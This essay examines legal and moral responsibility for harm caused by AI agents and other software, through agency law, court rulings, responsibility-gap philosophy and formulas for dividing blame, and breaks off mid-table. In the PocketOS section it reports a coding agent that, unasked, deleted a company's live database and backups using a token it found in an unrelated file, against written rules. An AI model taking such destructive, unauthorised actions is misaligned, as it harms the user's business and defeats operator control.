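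If an agency relationship exists, the next step is to determine the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act as she does. Some of this authority is implied, since nobody can spell out every detail. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by ten the next morning and will pay up to $100. One service costs $95, and a less reliable one costs $75. An agent who chooses the $95 service is probably within her authority. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

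An agent can also bind a principal without actual authority. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. DeMott gives an example from 1917, in which Thomas Edison's record company told an agent to hire singers for recitals but to make their pay depend on each recital's takings. The agent promised them unconditional fees. The court held the company to his promise because such fees were usual in the music business and the singers did not know about the limit. In 2006, a seller of old railway cars failed to recover about $116,000 from a company whose only visible link to the buyer was an email address. The judge remarked that if an email address were enough, even the night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

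For torts, which are civil wrongs such as careless injury, the main test is the scope of employment. An employer is liable if the employee was doing assigned work or otherwise acting under the employer's control. If a delivery driver runs a red light on his round, his employer is liable, even if it had told him to obey every signal. If he had gone off to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic, the employer would usually not be liable. The employer's liability is vicarious, meaning that the employer answers for someone else's wrong because of their relationship. The employee is still liable too, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that the injured person can sue both the agent (here, the employee) and the principal (the employer).

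According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability typically argue that they never had an agent or that the agent exceeded her authority. Both arguments become more tempting when the "agent" is a program.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A program cannot agree to act for anyone, so it does not fit the definition of an agent. It also owes no duties, and a claimant cannot sue it. According to DeMott, this is because a program is not a person in law. She regards it as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. A malfunction is therefore nothing like an employee's frolic, even if neither the designer nor the user expected it.

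Whether courts treat software as an agent can decide who bears a loss. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that a principal is not liable for acts that go beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If courts treated the benefits software as the office's agent, the office could argue that it never authorised the software to merge two women's records. The claimant would then have to pursue a program that owns nothing. On DeMott's view, the office can't use that argument, but the claimant still needs a ground for liability, such as carelessness or a statutory duty to restore payments.

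Human agents also have reasons to behave well that software lacks. Riedl and Desai point out that agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, and that they owe their principals loyalty, even in situations nobody specified in advance. Suppose shopping software finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the software has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach her duty. When software does it, an investigator has to look for the conflict of interest in the company that runs it.

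Under the American Law Institute's rules, a human agent loses actual authority once circumstances change so much that she should realise the principal would no longer agree to her acting, but a program keeps its access until someone revokes it.

Scholars disagree about how much of agency law to apply to software. *Governing AI Agents* describes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents at common law, but cites several writers who challenge it. It suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as software becomes more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses the law only as an analogy, partly because of the same concern over liability shields that Bryson and her colleagues raised about electronic persons. Greater autonomy would not remove that concern, because a more autonomous program is no better able to pay damages.

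In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". Many legal rules make liability depend on intent, so a company might escape them by having a program do what its employees used to do. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin proposed relying on objective standards, which judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent. A court could ask, for example, whether a company had taken reasonable care to stop its chatbot from defaming people. The duty would fall on the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program.

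*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* criticises Ayres and Balkin for writing as if software could itself be negligent or owe someone a duty of care, though it grants that they end up asking which people should be responsible. The criticism of their wording is fair, but it doesn't undermine the standard itself. Under that standard, the claimant in the benefits case would need to show that a reasonable office would have kept the second review after its staff had warned it about false matches. She would not need to show that anybody meant to stop a valid payment.

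### Court rulings on companies' software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare for bereaved travellers after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay, and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal's decisions do not set binding precedents, but its reasoning matches DeMott's view of software as an instrument.

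In June 2026, the Munich Regional Court took a similar approach to the AI-written summaries shown with Google's search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defences that users can check the summaries and that they know not to trust AI blindly. It held that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which makes them Google's own statements. Google's software rewrites what others have written into a new text, rather than directing people to it as traditional search results do. If the ruling stands, a general warning that AI makes mistakes will not be enough to protect a company in Google's position.

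Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, companies would have an incentive to replace human writers and doctors with software whose mistakes cost them nothing. The worry is reasonable, but the Canadian and German rulings address it without treating software as an agent, by holding companies responsible for their own websites and statements.

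*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination suit against a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and every employer turned him down. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let part of the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that the software went beyond applying the employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. If so, the employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring, and Lin saw no reason to treat that differently because software did the work.

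In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated. The supposed agent is Workday itself, a company that can accept a task, owe duties and pay damages, so the theory is compatible with the view that programs cannot be agents. Under this theory, a supplier that takes over part of a customer's decision may be liable for it along with the customer.

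### The deletion of PocketOS's data

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code for a developer, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The tool was doing routine work in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

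The tool used an API token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete stored data. One command deleted the live data in nine seconds, apparently along with the backups, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

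Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that the company had since recovered all the data. Crane confirmed this, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The two sides still disagree about tokens and backups. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token too much power. Crane also complains that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway on this point, but Crane had still heard nothing definite about recovery 30 hours after the deletion.

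Their accounts suggest the following division of the delegated task.

| Party | What it contributed | What it could have limited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | Set the task and safety rules, and stored the token where the tool could find it | Where it kept the token, and its reliance on one host for recent backups |
| Cursor | Built the tool that turned the model's output into commands | Which commands could run without a person's approval |
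| Anthropic | Trained the model that selected the deletion | The model's tendency to take irreversible steps without asking |
| Railway | Issued the token, carried out the command and stored the backups | The token's powers, the speed of deletion and the exposure of the backups |

If the coding tool had been a human contractor, he would have had no actual authority to delete the volume, because PocketOS's rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway might have argued that he had apparent authority because he presented a valid token from PocketOS's account. PocketOS could have replied that a token meant for managing domains is weak evidence of authority to delete data, much as an email address is weak evidence of authority to buy railway cars. Whichever argument a court accepted, PocketOS could have sued the contractor for exceeding his authority. It can't sue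 a program, so any claim has to be against one of the companies.

Crane highlighted a written "confession" in which the tool listed the rules it had broken. An investigator should give it little weight, because a language model produces such text on request after the event, not as a record of what led to the deletion. The rules file, the token's permissions and Railway's logs are better evidence.

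*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a general rule for chains like this one, that whoever receives an offer or request and could refuse it is responsible for accepting it. Under this rule, Cursor is responsible for acting on the model's output and Railway for accepting the command, while PocketOS has the final responsibility because it chose to use the whole arrangement. The rule is useful for finding the points where someone could have stopped the deletion, but it assigns too much blame to the customer, who can refuse only what is known to them. Crane says that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

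Most headlines said that the AI had gone "rogue". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, objects to such language. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. His remarks are not law, and they don't imply that developers must answer for every misuse of their products, since in 2024 he dissented when the Commission brought a case against a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews.

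The PocketOS case fits Ferguson's description only partly, as Brinsa points out. The tool broke its written instructions when it made the deletion, but it stayed within the access it had. An investigator therefore has to trace separately who wrote the instructions and who granted the access, because they may be different people.

Railway's part in that access looks hard to excuse. Its dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to those commands only after the incident. Crane also says customers had been asking for tokens with narrower permissions for years. If so, Railway had been warned, but Abdelwahab says such tokens were already available. Knowing what Railway's screen showed when Crane created the token would help divide the blame between them.

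## When nobody foresaw or controlled the error

Nobody who built or used the coding tool in the PocketOS case seems to have predicted that it would delete the company's live data. People are usually to blame only for what they could have known about and controlled, so some philosophers have concluded that machines that choose their own steps can do harm for which no one is responsible. Their critics reply that people can be to blame for relying on a machine they knew they could not predict.

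### The argument from control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine does what its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias thinks this is fair because an operator who knows from the manual what to expect has control over the machine. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

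No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias's argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control everything it does.
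3. So for some of the harm it causes, no maker or operator had enough control.
4. So it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible for that harm.

When nobody foresaw or controlled an error, Matthias attributes it to the machine itself, but he does not propose holding the machine responsible. He calls these cases the responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic how to shorten waiting times. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs his company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will fall, but it could not have predicted this wait. The lifts learn by trial and error, so they have to make some mistakes to find out what works.

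Programmers have lost control in stages. In a conventional program, someone wrote every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, and its makers discover what it will do mainly by testing it. If it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, point out that a regulator can approve a conventional model of car after examining one example, because every car of that model will behave the same way, but that cars that learn from their own journeys may come to behave differently from one another. An investigator may then be unable to tell whether an error came from the design or from something one car learned later.

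Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted the executive's wait. But he also dismisses statistics, on the grounds that knowing how well 97 per cent of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. The manufacturer can still infer from such a figure that some passengers will be stranded. People can limit how bad a machine's mistakes get even if they can't predict them. For example, the manufacturer could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the software has learned. Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", though it is often the main one for an investigator.

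### A weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

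The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who sent it anyway. Sparrow adds that an autonomous system can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and he compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home.

The commanding officer is the next candidate. An officer who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, because she accepted that risk when she fired. Sparrow thinks holding the officer responsible becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous, because she does not control the decisions of a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He rules out holding the machine responsible because punishment requires suffering. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so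 he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias, by contrast, expects society to keep its learning machines and thinks morality and law will have to adapt.

Sparrow's case against blaming the officer depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means only that the weapon works without supervision, the comparison with artillery still holds. If it means that the weapon chooses as a responsible adult does, the weapon should be to blame. Sparrow replies that a weapon could fall between the two, as child soldiers do. They are autonomous enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not enough to be responsible for what they do.

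In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think this example supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is clearly responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. Simpson and Müller accept that some killings fall into Sparrow's space. Two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys or sent them out, as somebody always does with a weapon.

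That convincingly answers Sparrow's claim that a weapon's partial autonomy excuses the people who use it, but it doesn't establish which of them is to blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the answer in the military chain of command.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that automation can also leave other kinds of responsibility unfilled:

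- Culpability: nobody can fairly take the blame. A car with an automated driving system has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor relies on software for a diagnosis and can't tell her patient the reasons for it.
- Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not say why it had made mistakes.
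- Active responsibility: people do not see, or do not fulfil, their duty to prevent harm. A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that it isn't her job to reduce the damage her products might do.

These gaps need different remedies. Software that explained its diagnoses would help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not make anyone blameworthy for a wrong diagnosis. An insurance fund could pay the patient without explaining the diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that even machines that do not learn can create gaps, since large bureaucracies have long created them without machines.

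The invented benefits case has no culpability gap, because the engineers knew about false matches and the managers had heard the warnings. The claimant could still face a gap in public accountability if nobody at the office could tell her why the software flagged her.

### Blame for errors that nobody predicted

The main reply to Matthias is that a person can be negligent or reckless without foreseeing the exact error. Someone is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person would, and reckless if she knowingly takes an unreasonable risk. A builder who throws bricks off a scaffold into a busy street doesn't know whom he will hit, but he is to blame when he hits someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply similar reasoning to a commander who consciously deploys an unpredictable weapon that then unlawfully kills civilians, and to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road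 knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider the point more controversial for developers, who have less power over such decisions.

The reply succeeds only if the kind of harm was foreseeable, the risk was unreasonable given the benefits and the alternatives, and the person could have reduced that risk. The harm that happened must also be of the kind that made the risk unreasonable, as Feinberg's account of fault requires.

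In the PocketOS case, Railway, the hosting company, may not have expected a coding tool to use a misplaced token to delete a customer's data. But Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard, which shows that mistaken deletions were a known danger. Applying the same delay to commands sent by programs would have reduced that danger. The case for blame is weaker with the learning lifts, because an occasional long wait may be acceptable if waits are shorter overall.

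Whether an error was foreseeable depends on how broadly the investigator describes the harm. If it is enough to foresee that "something might go wrong", everyone who uses complicated software is careless, but nobody is careless if they had to foresee that the software would confuse two particular claimants. A workable description is one that would have suggested a precaution. For example, "the software may credit one claimant with another's wages" suggests checking the payroll record.

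Someone who never thought about the danger is harder to judge. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes a disagreement about when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that it is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher holds that a person can be to blame without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if her ignorance comes from the beliefs and dispositions that make her who she is. Suppose an engineer never thinks of testing the software on people who share a name. On Zimmerman's view, she is to blame only if her ignorance results from something she knew was wrong, such as skipping a safety review that would have reminded her. On Sher's view, her inattentiveness could be enough. If records show that someone knowingly skipped a required step, an investigator doesn't need to choose between these views.

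### When everyone took due care

People can cause harm even when they are careful. Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge, which has to meet a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that people can reasonably demand given the cost of building the bridge, its value, how bad a collapse would be and who would suffer from one. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer and probably the inspector are responsible. But nobody is at fault if a well-built bridge is destroyed by a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and making it strong enough would have taken money from better uses.

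With some products, a single failure is weak evidence of whether the product is acceptably safe. Simpson and Müller suppose that an antimalarial drug is acceptable if no more than one patient in a thousand hallucinates. One man's hallucinations don't establish whether the drug meets that standard. Even if it does, the company may owe him compensation, because it sold a product that it knew could cause serious harm.

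Simpson and Müller apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons. They require the weapons to put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as is technologically feasible. If a weapon that meets both conditions kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but it is still unclear how far anyone can set similar standards for artificial intelligence. The two also worry that a test of technological feasibility leaves the decision to engineers. Courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying entirely on doctors' views of what is reasonable. This is a good objection to letting the industry set its own standard, but it doesn't show that blameless harm is impossible, and they accept that some culpability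 gaps are unavoidable.

Such harm could occur in a different version of the benefits case. The engineers print their warning on the first page of the manual, the office keeps its second reviewer, and the caseworker can see the payroll records. Then two employers merge. By coincidence, they had given the same staff number to two women with the same name and date of birth. The software has learned from past results to treat a matching staff number as decisive in doubtful cases, and it flags the wrong woman. Both reviewers see that the records agree, and the woman loses a week's rent money. If no reasonable test or check would have caught the coincidence, nobody is to blame. She still needs her money back and an explanation, and philosophers disagree about how to describe what is missing in such cases.

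### Whether there is a gap at all

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that such errors leave no gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), if investigators can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, then the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, so there is still no gap.

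Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue more formally that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame can't be both fitting and impossible, as a gap would require.

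Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people see responsibility gaps because they forget that some harms are accidents, or because they overlook people who are indirectly to blame. When a factory operator makes a mistake because managers left out a safety measure, the managers may be to blame although they were nowhere near the machine. People also ask how much blame a human would have deserved for doing what the machine did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this an anthropomorphic mistake, because a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, whom nobody would blame. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) also concludes that artificial intelligence leaves our judgements of responsibility intact. It holds that resentment towards such a system is out of place, much like anger at a broken-down car.

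The argument works against gaps as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define them. But Sparrow could restate his worry as a criticism of the decision to use the weapons. He could say, without claiming that blame is fitting, that it is wrong to adopt a way of fighting in which people regularly die and nobody can answer for their deaths.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem even if it existed. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) replies that accepting that there are such gaps while being indifferent to them makes no more sense than speaking of calamities that bother nobody. At most, this shows that people who call something a gap should be troubled by it, but not how much they should give up to avoid it.

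Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer more substantial reasons for concern. Like Véliz, they worry that people who regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful. They also worry that victims may go without compensation and that the public may look for a scapegoat. The compensation worry is the weakest, because a law or an insurance scheme can pay victims without blaming anyone. The worry about incentives is stronger, at least where a company can choose to use an unpredictable machine and then cite its unpredictability as an excuse. But the company can be to blame for making that choice.

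### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap". A machine has one if it has less control over what it does than it should, and so exposes people to an unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Both may injure someone, but only the drunk driver has a control gap, and he has it before he hits anyone.

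The duty to prevent control gaps falls on the people who make a machine's activity possible, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. They have four ways to do so:

- They can turn the machine into a moral agent, if that is possible.
- They can design it so that its operators understand it and can steer it for the right reasons, which is known as meaningful human control.
- They can add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage.
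- They can restrict where people use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The barriers and restrictions make the machine safer without improving its judgment, so they are often the more realistic options. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a human is not automatically acceptable, because the standard for machines may be higher.

This approach is useful because it lets an investigator look for a control gap before anyone is hurt and directs her to decisions that people can change. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a machine's control gap will be due to a failure by the people behind it. The benefits software may have relied too heavily on staff numbers even though no reasonable test would have revealed this. It would then have had a control gap, but nobody would be to blame. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence that a machine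 was too dangerous and that someone should have known.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". Separating these problems would help an investigator, because more evidence can solve the first but only a change to the machine or its use can solve the second.

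### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame but thinks some people still have a duty to respond. When a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have misunderstood what it is to be a parent. Goetze calls their connection to the child's behaviour moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins.

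Engineers are entangled with their software in this way because they choose its training data, set its goals and judge when it is ready. If the software harms someone, Goetze says they should take on some of the duties of a person at fault. They may need to apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened and change the system, or even stop supplying it for that use. The people who authorised and deployed the system are entangled too. Goetze does not think strict liability can replace these duties, because it leaves open how we should judge or treat the person who pays.

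This account describes well what the woman in the staff-number case is owed, but it is less clear how much each person owes her. Goetze says the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity. An engineer who cares little about her work would then owe less than a conscientious colleague who wrote less of the code. It would be fairer to base the duty on how much each person shaped the system and what they can do to put things right.

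Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) examines whether people can take responsibility for harm just by saying the right words. A promise can plausibly create a duty to explain or to pay, but it can't make someone blameworthy for an error she could not have prevented, just as paying a claim doesn't make an insurer blameworthy. A general's promise would be valuable to victims if it committed her to giving evidence and her government to paying compensation. Without such commitments, it could become a formality that lets everyone else avoid being questioned.

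### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He has in mind tragic choices, in which a person must sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. A doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever she chooses, she fails to do something she ought to have done. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that they aren't tragic, by accepting the burden, or by handing the decision to someone else. Danaher thinks that handing it to a machine can reduce the psychological and moral burden, but only if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

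Danaher claims only that this is sometimes true, and he admits that some designs make the burden heavier. Someone still has to decide how the software ranks patients, and that person may face the doctor's dilemma in advance and for thousands of patients at once. The families are also owed an explanation of the ranking. His argument is most persuasive as a reason not to blame the doctor who follows a fair procedure. It doesn't apply to the benefits office, where stopping the wrong woman's money was simply a mistake.

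### Working back through earlier decisions

When someone says that nobody could have foreseen an error, an investigator can test the claim by examining the decisions that came before the error.

1. Describe the harm by its kind, such as "a valid claim stopped because of someone else's wages". Find out who knew of that danger and who could have discovered it.
2. Examine the decision to use this machine for this task. Compare it with a simpler system or a trained person, and establish who gained from the choice and who bore the risk.
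3. Examine the engineers' work before release. This includes their hazard analysis (the search for ways the system could cause harm), their training data, their tests and what they told buyers about known limits.
4. Examine the conditions that the deploying agency set. Find out what the machine could do without approval, whether the operator had the time and information to step in, and whether anyone could undo a mistake.
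5. Examine what happened after release. If the machine went on learning, find out who checked it and what they did about complaints and near misses.
6. For each decision, ask whether the person was free to choose differently and whether a reasonable person would have done so, given what people could have known then. Take evidence from outsiders as well as from the profession concerned.

If a careless decision contributed to the harm, and the decision was careless because it risked that kind of harm, somebody is to blame even though nobody predicted the final error.

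If none of the decisions was faulty, the investigator should find that nobody was to blame, rather than blame the operator merely because she gave the final approval. The investigator should still name the people who will explain the error, compensate the victim and decide whether the machine stays in use. In the staff-number case, the engineers would explain why the software trusted staff numbers, and the office would apologise and restore the payment. They would also have to change the matching rule or justify keeping it. Clashing staff numbers are now a known danger, so if the office ignores them and another claimant loses her rent money, the office can no longer say that the error was unforeseeable.

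## Dividing responsibility by causal influence

When the engineers, the operator and the deploying agency all contributed to a harm, an investigator may have to say how much each contributed. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for grading responsibility for a single past event (a different measure, based on entropy, estimates an operator's usual influence over many decisions). To use one of these formulas, the investigator lists the acts that mattered, states how they combined to produce the harm, and says what each party could have done instead. Each party's degree of responsibility can then be calculated, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But different formulas give different results, and small changes to the list of acts can change the result a great deal.

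A variant of the benefits case shows the differences. Suppose only a second reviewer can cancel a flag, so the caseworker refers the file to that reviewer if she spots a false match. The claimant loses her rent money if the engineers' matching rule has confused her with another woman and either the caseworker misses the mistake or the office has abolished the second reviewer's post. In this variant, all three happened.

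### How many other facts would have to change

Lawyers usually start with but-for causes, events without which the harm would not have happened. The engineers' defect is one, because the payment would have continued if the software had told the two women apart. The caseworker's failure to spot the mistake and the office's failure to keep a reviewer are not but-for causes. If the caseworker had spotted the mistake, she would have had nobody to refer it to, and if the office had kept the reviewer, she still would not have sent him the file. Neither could have prevented the harm by acting properly alone, but the claimant would have kept her money if both had done so.

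In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) assign responsibility even when no single act made a difference, by letting the investigator change other facts before testing whether the outcome depends on the act. Their main example is an election that Mr B wins 11–0. No single vote decided the result, but if five of the voters had switched to his opponent, he would have won 6–5, and each of his remaining votes would have been decisive. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on her vote. Here k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for everyone who voted for the winner, so each has a degree of 1. The people who voted against him have a degree of 0 because they did not help cause his victory.

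In the benefits case, the steps are:

- Engineers: without the defect there would have been no harm, so k = 0 and their degree is 1/(0+1) = 1.
- Caseworker: the outcome depends on her only if the office has kept the reviewer. That is one change, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/(1+1) = 1/2.
- Office: the outcome depends on the reviewer only if the caseworker has spotted the mistake. Again k = 1, and the office's degree is 1/2.

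These degrees measure how close each party came to being decisive. They add up to 2, so they are not shares of responsibility. Dividing each by the total to get 50, 25 and 25 per cent would add a rule that Chockler and Halpern do not propose.

Designers can use the same calculation before anything goes wrong. If a component's degree of responsibility for the system working properly is 1, its failure alone will stop the system. If the degree is 1/3, the system can keep working after two failures.

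### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility depends on all the facts, including those nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. To calculate it, the investigator lists the situations the party thought possible before acting, works out the party's degree of responsibility in each, and averages the results, weighting each by how likely the situation was.

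Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But as far as each marksman knew, he had a one in ten chance of firing the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had a blank would have a degree of blame of 0, even if he fired the bullet. To avoid rewarding careless beliefs, an investigator can use the probabilities that the party should have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies after he prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what he believed, his degree of blame is 0. But if the danger was well documented, a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and measured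 the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, his degree of blame is high.

Suppose the engineers should have estimated a 0.2 chance that at least one of the later checks would fail. If either fails, the claimant loses her money and the engineers' degree of responsibility is 1. If both work, which has a 0.8 chance, there is no harm and their degree of responsibility is 0. Their degree of blame is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.2. If the office had told them before they supplied the software that it had no second reviewer, they should have estimated the chance of failure as 1, and their degree of blame would also be 1.

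The figure of 0.2 applies to only one claimant. If the software confuses twenty pairs of people, and each mistake has an independent 0.2 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one claimant loses money is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. The engineers' degree of blame for harming somebody is therefore also about 0.99. Someone judging the decision to sell the software should use the larger figure, because the engineers were choosing a risk for everyone whose file it would check.

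Evidence that emerges afterwards also affects the calculation. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before Glenn falls ill, the expected cost of the spraying to him is 10 per cent of $300, or $30. Once he has a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying. Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. Legal theories differ on whether to judge a party by what it believed, what it should have believed, or what it would believe after the event.

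### Shares that add up

Someone who has to divide a bill needs numbers with a fixed total. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, provides them. Imagine first that all three parties acted properly. Then switch them, one at a time, to what they actually did, and note whose switch brings about the harm. There are six possible orders:

| Order of switching | Party whose switch brings about the harm |
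| --- | --- |
| Engineers, caseworker, office | Caseworker |
| Engineers, office, caseworker | Office |
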